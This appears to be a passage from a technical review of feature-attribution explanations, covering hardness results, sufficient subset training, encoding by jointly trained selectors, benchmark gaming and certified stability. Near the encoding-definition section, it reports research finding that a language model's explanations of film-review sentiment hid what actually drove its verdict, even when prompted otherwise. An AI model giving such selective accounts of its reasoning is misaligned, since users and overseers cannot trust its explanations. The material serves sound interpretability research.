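Earlier hardness results covered yes-or-no features. Bassan and colleagues extended them to networks with continuous inputs and added the baseline case. Their theorems apply to networks built from ReLU units, a common type that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the table, $n$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any positive number, however small.

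| Sufficiency | Finding the smallest subset | Coming within a factor of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard for $n^{1-\alpha}$ |
| Probabilistic | $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-hard | NP-hard for $n^{1-\alpha}$ |
| Robust | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ |

Like $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$, the class $\Sigma_2^P$ probably contains problems much harder than those in NP. Robust sufficiency is harder than baseline sufficiency because checking a proposed subset requires showing that no permitted fill changes the network's output, while checking a baseline subset takes a single run of the network.

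The proof for the baseline case shows why the search is hard even with a single fixed fill. It starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Given a formula with $n$ variables that is false when all of them are true, the proof uses a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all $n$ inputs are 1. The task is to explain the network's output on the all-ones input, with zeros as the fill. Keeping a subset of features sets those variables to true and the others to false. If the subset leaves anything out, the output stays 1 only when this choice makes the formula true. A sufficient subset with fewer than $n$ features therefore exists exactly when the formula can be true, so a fast method for finding the smallest subset would also solve satisfiability.

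For approximation in the baseline case, Bassan and colleagues argue instead from the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph. That step doesn't work as written, because their smallest subset corresponds to the points left out of the group, and a good approximation for those points can be a poor one for the group itself. The result still holds, because the satisfiability construction can prove it. We can add a very large number of unused inputs to the neural network while keeping the rule that it outputs 1 when every input is 1. If the formula can be true, a subset no larger than the original $n$ is sufficient. Otherwise, only the full set is. Even a rough approximation would distinguish the two cases.

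These are worst-case results, so a heuristic may still do well on typical networks. A trained network can output a subset quickly, but training doesn't guarantee that the subset is the smallest, or even sufficient.

### Training on masks from the network itself

In sufficient subset training, the network produces a label and a mask together, and its loss combines a prediction loss, a faithfulness loss and a size loss. The mask starts as a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, and features that score at least 0.5 form the subset $S$. The network then runs a second time, on an input that keeps the features in $S$ and replaces the rest with values $z$. The faithfulness loss compares this second run with the network's own first answer:

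$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} = \text{CE}\big(h_1(x_S; z_{\bar S}),\ \arg\max_j h_1(x)_j\big),$$

where $h_1$ is the label output, $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$, and CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the intended label a low probability. Without the size loss the network could keep everything, and with too much weight on it the subset would shrink until the label changed.

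The replacement values are constants for baseline sufficiency and random draws for probabilistic sufficiency. For robust sufficiency, an attack changes the features outside $S$ in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the prediction loss.

Bassan and colleagues compared their trained networks with three search methods they ran on ordinary networks. The table shows the average share of pixels in the subset and the share of test images whose subset survived the attack.

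| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Seconds per ImageNet picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 1.42%, 99.28% | 12.99%, 90.43% | 0.46%, 80.88% | about 0.0001 |
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.08% | 0.87%, 84.64% | 0.15%, 77.32% | 262.42 |
| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.51% | 20.88%, 86.47% | 20.29%, 88.94% | 118.6 |
| Gradient search | 40.36%, 97.56% | 60.7%, 92.41% | 78.97%, 90.92% | 266.5 |

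The clearest gain is speed, since the trained network produces the subset along with its prediction. On MNIST it also had the smallest subsets and the highest survival rate. On the other two datasets, no method was best on both measures. The survival rates come from different networks, so a higher rate may come from a network that tolerates the attack better rather than from a better choice of pixels.

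### Small subsets of nearly intact pictures

The subset is only 0.46% of the photograph, but the attack can change each of the other pixels by at most 12% of its full range, so the rest of the picture remains visible. A network that tolerates slight noise could keep its label with an empty subset while relying on the whole image.

Bassan and colleagues' cross-checks show how much the choice of masked inputs matters. When they blacked out everything outside the subsets from robust training on MNIST, only 11.82% of predictions stayed the same, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. A network trained with the black fill kept 96.52% of its predictions, but its subsets covered 23.69% of the image instead of 1.42%. When they replaced the missing pixels on CIFAR-10 with random values from the full range, the subsets grew to about half of the image, and only 15.95% were sufficient.

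The text results are easier to interpret because the mask token does hide a word. On IMDB film reviews, the trained model kept 28.96% of the tokens, and 98.05% of its subsets preserved the label when the mask token replaced the rest. SIS did almost as well on an ordinary model, keeping 22.57% of the tokens and preserving the label 97.89% of the time, but it took 15 seconds per review, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the trained model. Training made a large difference on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The trained model's subsets covered 39% of the tokens and were sufficient 95.88% of the time, compared with 12.74% and 49.29% for SIS.

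The subsets grew to 49.7% of the tokens on IMDB and 53.69% on SNLI when random words replaced the mask token. These figures are suspiciously close to one half. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues found that subsets settled at 50% of the image when the size loss had almost no weight, apparently because the scores started at random around the 0.5 threshold and hardly moved. The text subsets may be that large because the task requires that many tokens, or because training barely shrank them.

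Training for one kind of sufficiency may not help with another. On SNLI, subsets from a model trained with the mask token were sufficient only 44.81% of the time when random words replaced the masked words. Subsets from a model trained with random words were sufficient 93.12% of the time when tested with the mask token. On IMDB, between 75% and 78% of subsets were sufficient after a switch in either direction. Before training a model, developers therefore need to know which replacement an auditor will use.

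### Why random masks failed in one study

Bhalla and colleagues trained on randomly masked inputs, a method they called input dropout, and got poor results. When only the digit was left in Hard MNIST images, the output of the network trained this way changed even more than the original network's. But Madsen and colleagues found that random masking worked well. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

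Bhalla and colleagues measured how far the probabilities moved, which is almost exactly what DiET trains a network to minimise. Their dropout network learned from the correct labels and had no loss term to keep its output steady. Madsen and colleagues instead checked that performance on intact text held up and that masked text produced typical activations inside the model. They didn't require steady probabilities. The dropout network's average movement of 0.167 is also fairly small. The probability of the right digit could have fallen from 0.97 to about 0.89, for example, which would leave the label unchanged and satisfy Bassan and colleagues' definitions.

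The masks in the dropout study also differed from the one in the test. Random masks that cover most of an image usually cover most of the digit too, so a network learns to make uncertain predictions for mostly blank images. In the test, the image is mostly blank but the digit is intact, a combination that random masking almost never produces. Text has a similar problem in principle, but RoBERTa already has a token that means "missing" and was pretrained on text with gaps. An image network has no such token, and a flat patch of colour used as a mask could also be part of the picture.

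Leaving half of each batch unmasked may also matter. If the dropout network was trained only on masked images, its training resembled the version of masked fine-tuning that lost performance and often failed to converge. Adding unmasked images and varying the masking rate on Hard MNIST would help separate these explanations. Until then, the poor result is evidence only against this way of using random masks on images.

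### Questions that each choice allows

| | Random masks | Masks from the network | DiET's best mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked inputs in training | Every level of masking, with a tiny sample of the possible masks | The network's current subset for each input, with one kind of fill | The current best mask for each input, with one kind of fill |
| Extra training | About twice as many passes through the data | At least two runs per example, and many more for robust sufficiency | Repeated mask searches and retraining, starting from a finished model |
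| Cost of explaining a new input | From one gradient calculation to many thousands of runs | Almost nothing | A new mask search |
| Question that suits the training | What happens if any chosen set of words is missing? | Is the network's own subset enough? | Is the mask from the search enough? |

Training for robust sufficiency can take much longer than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it took 3,159 seconds, compared with 477, and on ImageNet it took about four times as long.

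Training on random masks gives an auditor the most freedom to choose which words to remove. Suppose a model labels a review negative and its explanation marks "thin plot", but the reviewer's complaint about the sound might also have been enough for that label. After masked fine-tuning, the auditor can keep only the complaint about the sound, or remove only "thin plot", and the model will have been trained on inputs with gaps of that size. The auditor can also compare attribution methods that didn't exist when the model was trained. DiET and sufficient subset training don't train a network on inputs that are missing important features, so the comprehensiveness half of the erasure test remains hard to interpret for both.

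A mask from the network is more convenient for someone who needs an explanation with every prediction and will check only that explanation. But the same layers produce both the label and the mask, so the pattern of kept features can itself reveal the label, a failure called encoding. Random masks don't have this problem in training because their positions don't depend on the label.

Developers could combine the approaches by training a network to produce its own subset while also showing it random ones. For future work, Bassan and colleagues suggest the similar idea of varying the kind of fill from batch to batch so that the subsets hold up under more than one kind of fill.

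## Passing the test without revealing what was used

A masked picture gives a network both the values of the visible pixels and their positions. If the method that chose the positions had access to the whole picture, the positions can reveal the label, which is called encoding. Suppose the masks always leave the top left corner visible on camel photographs and the bottom right corner on cow photographs. A network could then identify the animal correctly without seeing any part of it. Such masks pass the sufficiency half of the erasure test, but they show the user only a patch of sky or grass.

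### Ten digits from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector looks at the whole input and chooses which features to show. A predictor sees only those features and predicts the label. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big],$$

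where $s$ is the selector's mask, $m(x,s)$ is the masked input and $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of features shown. Two well-known examples are L2X, which shows a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty, and INVASE, which has a penalty for each feature. Both are convenient because the selector can explain a new input in a single pass.

When L2X's selector could pass only one pixel of each MNIST digit to the predictor, the predictor was still right 96.0% of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. The selector had learned to recognise the digit and encode it in the position of the pixel it chose.

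The first of two lemmas in the paper shows that this is the best solution to the training problem when the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features. Under these conditions, the best selector shows at most one feature. With $D$ features, $D$ masks show one feature and one mask shows none, so each class can have its own mask. The selector classifies the input and picks the mask for that class, and the predictor maps the mask back to the class. Its predictions are then perfect, so showing more features would only increase the penalty.

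A selector needs only ten masks to encode the MNIST digits, one for each, and 785 masks select at most one pixel. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to uncertain labels by letting each mask stand for a set of probabilities, such as 70% for a 3 and 30% for an 8. Allowing up to two pixels raises the number of masks to 307,721, so a selector could encode small differences in uncertainty.

### Features that only steer a branch

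The second lemma shows that a jointly trained selector can leave out a feature that affects the label only by determining which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin therefore matters for every patient, but the selector can leave it out.

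In the proof, the true rule is a tree in which each branch ends in a different set of features. One selector shows both the features that determine the branch and the final features. Another shows only the final features, which are enough to identify the branch. For example, if it shows the heart scan but no X-ray, the predictor can infer that troponin was abnormal. Both selectors allow equally good predictions, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favors it.

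On three artificial datasets with one such steering feature, L2X showed it for 24.3% to 61.5% of inputs, and INVASE for 37.6% to 47.2%. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, repeated the test with the same kind of data and got about 58% for L2X and 51% for INVASE. They explain that the figure might be near one half because the predictor can treat the 0 that replaces a hidden feature as a code for one side of the branch, so the selector needs to show the feature only on the other side. When they corrected only this omission by hand, the share of important features that INVASE found rose from 83% to 90% before the correction to over 99% after it.

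### A judge trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is a separate judge called EVAL-X. It learns to predict the label from inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability one half, regardless of the input or label. The positions of the visible features therefore carry no information about the label, so the judge has no code to learn. A perfectly trained judge would give the true probability of the label given the visible values. REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector has to find small sets of features from which that predictor can predict the label.

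The table compares each method's accuracy on MNIST with the judge's accuracy on the same masked images. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

Joint training is the likely cause of the gap, because BASE-X otherwise shares most of its details with REAL-X. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by showing a few pixels or none. ROAR would not have detected this, because a network retrained on the masked images can learn the code too.

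The exact figure for L2X is less reliable. A judge trained on images that each show about half of their 784 pixels will almost never have been given an image with only one, so L2X's masks are unlike its training data. Drawing the masking rate at random during training, as Madsen and colleagues did for text, would cover such masks. The verdict on L2X would surely stand, since one pixel can't support 96% accuracy without encoding, but with less extreme masks it could be hard to tell whether a low score comes from encoding or from the judge's own errors. Jethani and colleagues checked for this on artificial data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than those models but preserved the main pattern. The same check isn't possible for 784 pixels because there are too many subsets.

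They also tested the methods on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. EVAL-X's accuracy on the masks from L2X, INVASE and BASE-X was between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the masks for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's masks had an average rank of 1.08, and those of the next best method had 2.29. This is evidence that REAL-X's masks are useful to doctors, though a ranking by people can't show what the predictor used.

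Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but replace hidden features with random draws from the values those features take in the data, so that the predictor can't easily distinguish real features from replaced ones. Their method, Hide&Seek, identified the steering feature in all the inputs in a typical run. It took 5 seconds to train and run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X. It did less well with correlated features from credit-card records, finding 67% of the important features on one task where INVASE found all of them.

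They also state that encoding becomes impossible if the draws depend on the visible features, because the altered inputs then look like real data. But a selector can still encode the label in inputs that look real. Suppose $x_1$ and the label are independent, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The selector shows $x_1$ when it equals the label and replaces it with a new coin flip when it doesn't. The value the predictor receives is still $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, but it now matches the label three times in four. REAL-X avoids this because its predictor has learned from random masks that $x_1$ doesn't help predict the label.

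### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding through conditional dependence. Let $x_v$ be the values of a set of features $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the explanation shows exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some set it shows,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v.$$

An explanation encodes if someone who already knows the values of its features can still learn about the label from the fact that they were selected. An explanation that doesn't encode has a "what you see is what you get" property, because it contains all the informative inputs used to produce it.

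The definition covers both of Jethani and colleagues' lemmas. It also reveals a weakness in their judge, which a simplified version of one of Puli and colleagues' examples illustrates. Three features are coin flips. The label copies $x_1$ when $x_3 = 1$ and copies $x_2$ when $x_3 = 0$. A judge that sees only $x_1$ should give a probability of 0.75 that the label equals it, and likewise for $x_2$. Three possible explanations then score as follows:

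| Features shown | Encodes? | Judge's accuracy | Average log-probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ and the feature that the label copies | No | 100% | 0 |
| Only the feature that the label copies | Yes | 100% | −0.29 |
| Always $x_1$ | No | 75% | −0.56 |

The second explanation hides $x_3$, but the judge is right every time because the visible feature always matches the label. Accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish it from the full explanation. The log-probability does, but it still ranks the encoding explanation above the honest but incomplete one that always shows $x_1$.

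REAL-X has the same weakness. With a penalty per feature between 0.29 and 0.40, it would score better on its own objective by hiding $x_3$. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial tests the penalty was 0.05 or 0.1, which may be why REAL-X always found the steering feature.

Puli and colleagues prove that the scores EVAL-X, ROAR and FRESH (which retrains a classifier on the explanations) can all fail to rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They propose STRIPE-X, a score that ranks them correctly, and use it to find encoding in explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. According to the final version of *Explanations that reveal all*, the model's explanations were encoding even when the prompt asked for non-encoding ones. So encoding doesn't require a selector and predictor that were trained together. A model that has read the whole review can pick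 out phrases that suit its verdict and leave out whatever led it to choose them.

### A product label and the recovery theorem

Encoding also affects the model class that Bhalla and colleagues defined. In the earlier dataset, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is the sign of their product. The fill $Q$ replaces erased features with 0. A model that doesn't encode and one that does can both be right on all the real data, but they differ when features are erased. The model that doesn't encode gives each label probability 1/2 whenever a feature is missing. The encoding model predicts "plus" when only $x_1$ is visible and "minus" when only $x_2$ is visible.

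With the encoding model, a mask showing only $x_1$ passes the test for every positive input, and a mask showing only $x_2$ passes for every negative one. The output doesn't change, so these masks pass even with a tolerance of zero, even though neither value alone gives any information about the label.

Whether the encoding model belongs to the class for $Q$ depends on its answer when everything is erased:

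| Model | Answer to two zeros | Mask for plus | Mask for minus | Average size with zeros | Smallest average with any fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Half and half | Both | Both | 2 | 0.5 |
| Encoding | Half and half | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Encoding | Plus | None | $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column uses the positive example $(1, 1)$ as the fill, the trick that excluded model A earlier. Positive inputs then need no features, and negative inputs need only one, the $-1$, which makes the product negative. As before, no fill can do better.

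Under the original definition, only the last model belongs to the class for the zero fill, so the honest model is excluded. The last model is a best possible predictor, but its masks show either nothing or a single uninformative number.

The theorem guarantees that such a predictor's masks recover the signal if the signal is non-redundant, meaning that when the smallest mask keeps all the label information, no label information is left outside it. This condition has two possible readings.

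- **Only the values of the kept features count.** Neither feature predicts the label alone, so the smallest mask that keeps all the information has both. Nothing is left over, and the signal is non-redundant. The theorem therefore applies, but its conclusion is false, because the model's masks never show both features.
- **The pattern of blanks counts too.** Hiding everything for positive inputs and showing $x_2$ for negative ones now keeps all the information, with half a feature on average. Any masks this small must hide everything for one of the labels. What they leave behind for those inputs is the whole input, which reveals the label. The signal is therefore redundant, and the theorem doesn't apply.

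The second reading keeps the theorem true, but the theorem would then exclude most of the clear-cut tasks it was meant for. The same argument works for any dataset with two labels in which the input determines the label and a blank can't be mistaken for a real value. In every such dataset, hiding everything for one label and showing a single feature for the other keeps all the information.

The repaired class definition handles this case better because it admits only fills that never make the model more confident than the kept features justify. The zero fill fails this condition for both encoding models, because it makes their predictions certain when $x_1$ alone should leave them undecided. The honest model, with its two-feature masks, is back in the class. But checking the condition for a real network requires knowing how much confidence each set of features justifies, which a judge like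 EVAL-X is meant to estimate.

### How exposed is distractor erasure tuning?

Neither of DiET's losses includes such a condition. On the product-label data, the encoding model that outputs "plus" for two zeros makes every term zero except the size of the masks, which is a quarter of the honest model's. A perfect optimiser would therefore produce the encoding model. The same is true of the cow-and-camel task, where a network could classify every intact picture correctly while its masks turn camel photographs completely grey and leave one block visible in each cow photograph.

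Training may never produce such a code. DiET starts from a network trained without the masks, so no code exists at the beginning. Bhalla and colleagues also search for each mask separately, without a selector network that could learn a rule for choosing positions. But a code could still develop gradually. Suppose early masks happen to leave the left edge visible more often for camels than for cows. The weight step trains the network on those masked pictures, so it may start to associate a visible left edge with camels. The next search will then find that the left edge is enough for some camels, which strengthens the association. The random fill colours used in tuning don't prevent this, because each fill is uniform and its outline remains visible.

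Coarse masks offer little protection either. They reduce the number of positions from 50,176 to 784, but the hair-colour task needs only three different masks. They help mainly because people can more easily notice a block in an odd place.

The planted clues provide better evidence. DiET's masks marked most of the noise patch on the X-rays, whereas arbitrarily chosen positions would hardly have overlapped with it. The masks' overlap with the digits in Hard MNIST also rules out a code as crude as L2X's. It does not rule out partial encoding, in which a mask shows real strokes of the digit but the choice of strokes also helps to reveal the label.

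DiET's masks also generally did better than gradient-based attributions on the original networks, which had no opportunity to learn a code. Of these checks, only this one covers CelebA. The wrinkles and bow ties in the CelebA masks look sensible, but that only shows that the masks are plausible.

### Sufficient subset training

Sufficient subset training is more exposed because Bassan and colleagues train the label and the mask together, as L2X and INVASE do. Their predictor must also classify complete inputs, whereas L2X's sees only masked ones. This doesn't rule out a code, since the network can usually tell masked inputs from complete ones and respond to them differently.

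The size of the subsets suggests that training didn't find the perfect code. With a black fill on MNIST, the trained network kept nearly a quarter of the pixels, although a perfect code would need at most one. The small subsets from robust training also aren't evidence of encoding, because the rest of the picture was still visible.

The text results are harder to judge. For one negative film review, the network kept "found this", "off" and "Don't", and left out "really hard". Bassan and colleagues consider this selection intuitive, but "found this" expresses no opinion. The network may have kept those words because their positions help it, because the size penalty was too weak to remove them, or because it uses them in a way people wouldn't.

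Bassan and colleagues measured sufficiency with the same network that had learned to produce the subsets. Its high score on film reviews could therefore mean either that the subsets are informative or that the network has learned to use them as a code.

### Tests that could settle it

An independent judge would help with both procedures. *Don't be fooled* (2023) uses one to compare attribution methods, training a surrogate model on masked inputs and testing it on the features each method ranks highest. For DiET, the judge should learn to predict the tuned network's answers instead of the true labels, because the masks are meant to explain that network. Its training masks should have the same block size as DiET's and cover every level of masking. If the tuned network is right on 98% of its own masked pictures and the judge is right on only 60% of the same pictures, the masks probably carry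 information that the visible pixels don't.

Training a classifier on the outlines alone would be simpler but less conclusive, because an accurate mask of a camel is shaped like a camel. The classifier could predict the label from that outline without any encoding.

Swapping masks between photographs would test whether the network uses the mask's outline or the visible pixels. An experimenter could apply the mask from a camel photograph to a cow photograph. If the network answers "camel", it is using the outline, whereas "cow" or an uncertain answer means it is using the pixels. In the product-label case, applying a positive example's mask to a negative example would expose either encoding model at once, because it would still answer "plus". With photographs, the swapped mask might hide everything useful, so the experimenter would need many pairs and should look for consistent errors towards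 the label of the mask's original photograph. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Bassan and colleagues report such a test.

### When the test becomes the target

Encoding is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. DiET and sufficient subset training both optimise a form of the erasure test, so a good score on that test may be weak evidence that their explanations are right.

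*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how far such scores can rise without any improvement in the explanations. The ERASER benchmark scores explanations of text classifiers on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The paper's method adds a detector to an existing classifier. The detector learns to recognise whether a text is intact, contains only the words highlighted by the explanation, or has had those words removed. In the last two cases, it also learns to predict which label the classifier gave the full text. The original classifier still handles intact texts. For the other texts, the system gives the predicted label a probability of one if only the highlighted words remain and zero if they have been removed.

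The predictions and explanations for intact reviews stay the same, but the scores change greatly. The table shows comprehensiveness for film reviews, where higher is better:

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words scored higher with the detector than any real explanation did without it. The detector correctly classified the input type for 85% to 94% of these texts, so masked reviews were easy to tell from intact ones.

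This result is troubling for any method that trains a network's response to masked inputs. The modified system passes the erasure test for random words, yet on intact reviews it uses whatever the original classifier used. Passing the test therefore shows how a model responds to erasure. To infer what the model relies on when nothing is missing, we must also assume that it processes masked and intact inputs in much the same way.

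Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X. For each film review, they took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words that appear most often with that label relative to the other. They used nothing else from the classifier. EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time with ten words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. They count a drop of less than ten points as a failure to detect encoding.

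In defence of EVAL-X, these words do carry information about a review's sentiment, and it is meant to test whether the visible values predict the label, not which words a particular classifier used. But the attack also involves a kind of encoding that the judge misses. Many reviews contain both praise and criticism, and showing only the words that support the verdict hides whatever decided between them.

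Hsia and colleagues accept that optimising a metric can be useful. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet took real advances in computer vision, and they think improving the score on any good benchmark should also require real advances. They compare explanation metrics to early definitions of privacy, which researchers proposed and criticised until they arrived at differential privacy, a mathematically rigorous standard.

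Bhalla and colleagues could also reply that stability under erasure is partly a goal in itself. An engineer who wants to grey out the sky and still get a meaningful answer needs a network with that property, and training for it is a reasonable way to get one. The objection applies when someone treats the resulting score as evidence that the masks are correct. That evidence has to come from a measure that training didn't optimise, such as overlap with a planted clue or the effect of moving that clue.

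Masked fine-tuning avoids part of the problem by training on masks unrelated to any explanation. The model isn't rewarded for making a particular attribution look good, so the score can still distinguish better attributions from worse ones. But a developer who wanted high scores could add Hsia and colleagues' detector to the finished model. An auditor would catch the crudest version by scoring random words as a control, since random words should score badly. This control might miss a detector that responds only to the masks an auditor is expected to use.

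## When the guarantee is a proof

When a model is said to have a property "by construction", training may have encouraged the property, a test on held-out data may have found it, or a theorem may guarantee it for that particular model and input. Researchers have called all three kinds of property verifiable, but only the theorem gives a certificate.

DiET's losses reward stable outputs under erasure, and Bhalla and colleagues measured how often the tuned networks kept their labels. For a new photograph, a user can run the network with and without the mask and compare the outputs, but this checks only one mask and one fill. A slightly different mask might give a different answer, as when the label for a ladybird changed to "eft" after a few more pixels were made visible. Ruling this out for every nearby mask takes a theorem. The recovery theorem doesn't help, because it concerns ideal predictors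 and not the networks that tuning produces.

### Multiplicative smoothing

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) give a similar example in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. A Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, labels a picture "goldfish" and keeps that label when shown only the quarter of the picture that SHAP ranks highest. Revealing one more patch changes the label to "axolotl". Xue and colleagues call an attribution stable if revealing more of the input, in any combination, never changes the label. Testing for stability only involves restoring missing features to their true values, whereas robust sufficiency lets them take any permitted values.

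If an attribution marks 16 of 64 patches, there are $2^{48}$ ways to reveal more of the picture, or about 280 trillion. Nobody can test them all, so Xue and colleagues change the classifier in a way that makes a bound possible. They take any classifier $h$ and average it over random masks $s$ that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\, h(x \odot s), \qquad P(s_i = 1) = \lambda.$$

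The smoothed classifier $f$ can't react strongly to any one patch, because most of the random masks hide it when $\lambda$ is small. The proof makes this exact:

1. Take two versions of a picture that differ only in whether one patch is visible. A random mask keeps that patch with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise $h$ receives the same input both times.
2. Each label's probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can change by at most 1 when the patch survives. Its average can therefore change by at most $\lambda$.
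3. If the versions differ in $r$ patches, the chance that at least one survives is no more than $\lambda r$, so each label's average probability changes by at most $\lambda r$.
4. In the worst case, the leading label loses $\lambda r$ and the runner-up gains $\lambda r$. The leader stays ahead as long as $2\lambda r$ is smaller than the gap between them.

If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two highest probabilities when only the marked features are visible, the number of features that can safely be added is

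$$r = \frac{f_A - f_B}{2\lambda},$$

rounded down. Suppose $\lambda = 1/8$ and the smoothed classifier gives "goldfish" 0.80 and "axolotl" 0.10 on the 16 marked patches. The gap is 0.70, so $r = 0.70/0.25 = 2.8$. With two more patches, "goldfish" is at least 0.55 and "axolotl" at most 0.35. With three, the limits are 0.425 and 0.475, so the label might change. The certificate covers all 1,176 ways of adding one or two of the 48 hidden patches.

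The same argument also works starting from the complete picture, where the gap gives a number of patches that can be hidden without changing the label.

The theorem holds for any $h$, however it was trained, because it uses only the range of the outputs. Training still affects whether the certificate is useful. A classifier that does badly on masked pictures will have a small gap and a radius of zero, so Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on randomly masked inputs. The usual way to smooth a classifier is to add random noise, but they multiply by a random mask instead, because noise added to a mask can turn a 0 into another number and reveal part of a hidden patch.

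Averaging over every possible mask of 64 patches would take $2^{64}$ runs. But the proof doesn't require patches to survive independently, so a much smaller set of masks is enough. The patches are arranged in a fixed order around a circle, and each mask keeps eight consecutive patches. There are 64 such masks, one for each starting position, and each patch is kept by exactly eight of them. Averaging the 64 runs therefore gives the smoothed output exactly.

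The shortcut makes the guarantee slightly weaker. With independent masks, the chance that at least one of three added patches survives is $1-(7/8)^3 = 0.33$, rather than 0.375. In the goldfish example, this would keep "goldfish" above 0.46 and "axolotl" below 0.44, so a third patch would be safe.

The radius $r$ also can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, because the gap can't exceed 1. That limit is four patches at $\lambda = 1/8$ and only one at $\lambda = 1/2$. To cover all $2^{48}$ combinations, the limits on adding and hiding patches would each have to reach 24. That requires $\lambda \le 1/48$, so the classifier would receive one or two patches at a time. Lowering $\lambda$ also reduces accuracy.

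Xue and colleagues tested the method on two image networks and on RoBERTa. They searched for extra patches that would change a Vision Transformer's label and often found none, even when adding up to half of the picture, far beyond the certified radius. This suggests that the certificate is very conservative, though a failed search doesn't prove stability.

### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often the label survives instead of whether it always does. Their stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the label unchanged. To estimate it, they draw $N$ additions at random and count how many keep the label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, guarantees that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with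 probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, $N$ is 150. $N$ doesn't depend on the input size or the radius, and the method works on any classifier without smoothing. The certificate applies to one model and one input, and it is statistical, so about one estimate in ten may be off by more than 0.1.

A high stability rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an attribution marks 49 of 196 patches, and one of the 147 hidden patches changes the label whenever it is visible. There are 529,544 ways to reveal at most three hidden patches, including none, and only 2% of them include that patch. The stability rate is therefore 98%, even though revealing that one patch changes the label. Almost all of the 529,544 combinations reveal exactly three patches, so the rate hardly reflects what happens when a user reveals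 one.

Jin and colleagues describe a related certificate for strict stability, which requires that no possible addition change the label. Their certificate guarantees something weaker. If 22 random additions all keep the label, then with 90% confidence no more than 10% of possible additions would change it. They acknowledge that their certificates are statistical, don't protect against an adversary, and may be insufficient when the stakes are high.

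In return, the method gives useful answers at radii that multiplicative smoothing can't reach. On ImageNet, it showed that LIME and SHAP attributions were more stable than gradient-based ones, even when it added up to 100 of the 196 patches. All the attribution methods beat randomly chosen patches. On RoBERTa, they were harder to tell apart.

Sampling also removes the need for heavy smoothing. The earlier certificate guarantees nothing when $\lambda$ is above 1/2, but an engineer who estimates the stability rate can smooth as lightly as they like, or not at all. In tests on 200 images and 200 short texts, smoothing with $\lambda$ of at least 1/2 generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for ResNet, an older type of image network, and reduced accuracy only slightly.

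Jin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They write the output as a sum of contributions from sets of features, where a set contributes only when all its members are visible. Smoothing multiplies the contribution of a set of $k$ features by $\lambda^k$, because the random mask has to leave all $k$ visible. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a contribution of 0.4 from one patch shrinks to 0.2, and the same contribution from a pair shrinks to 0.1. Revealing a patch changes the output only through sets that include it. They conclude that if the original classifier's stability rate is at least $1 - Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ measures these contributions and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary, then the smoothed classifier's is at least $1 - \lambda Q/\gamma$.

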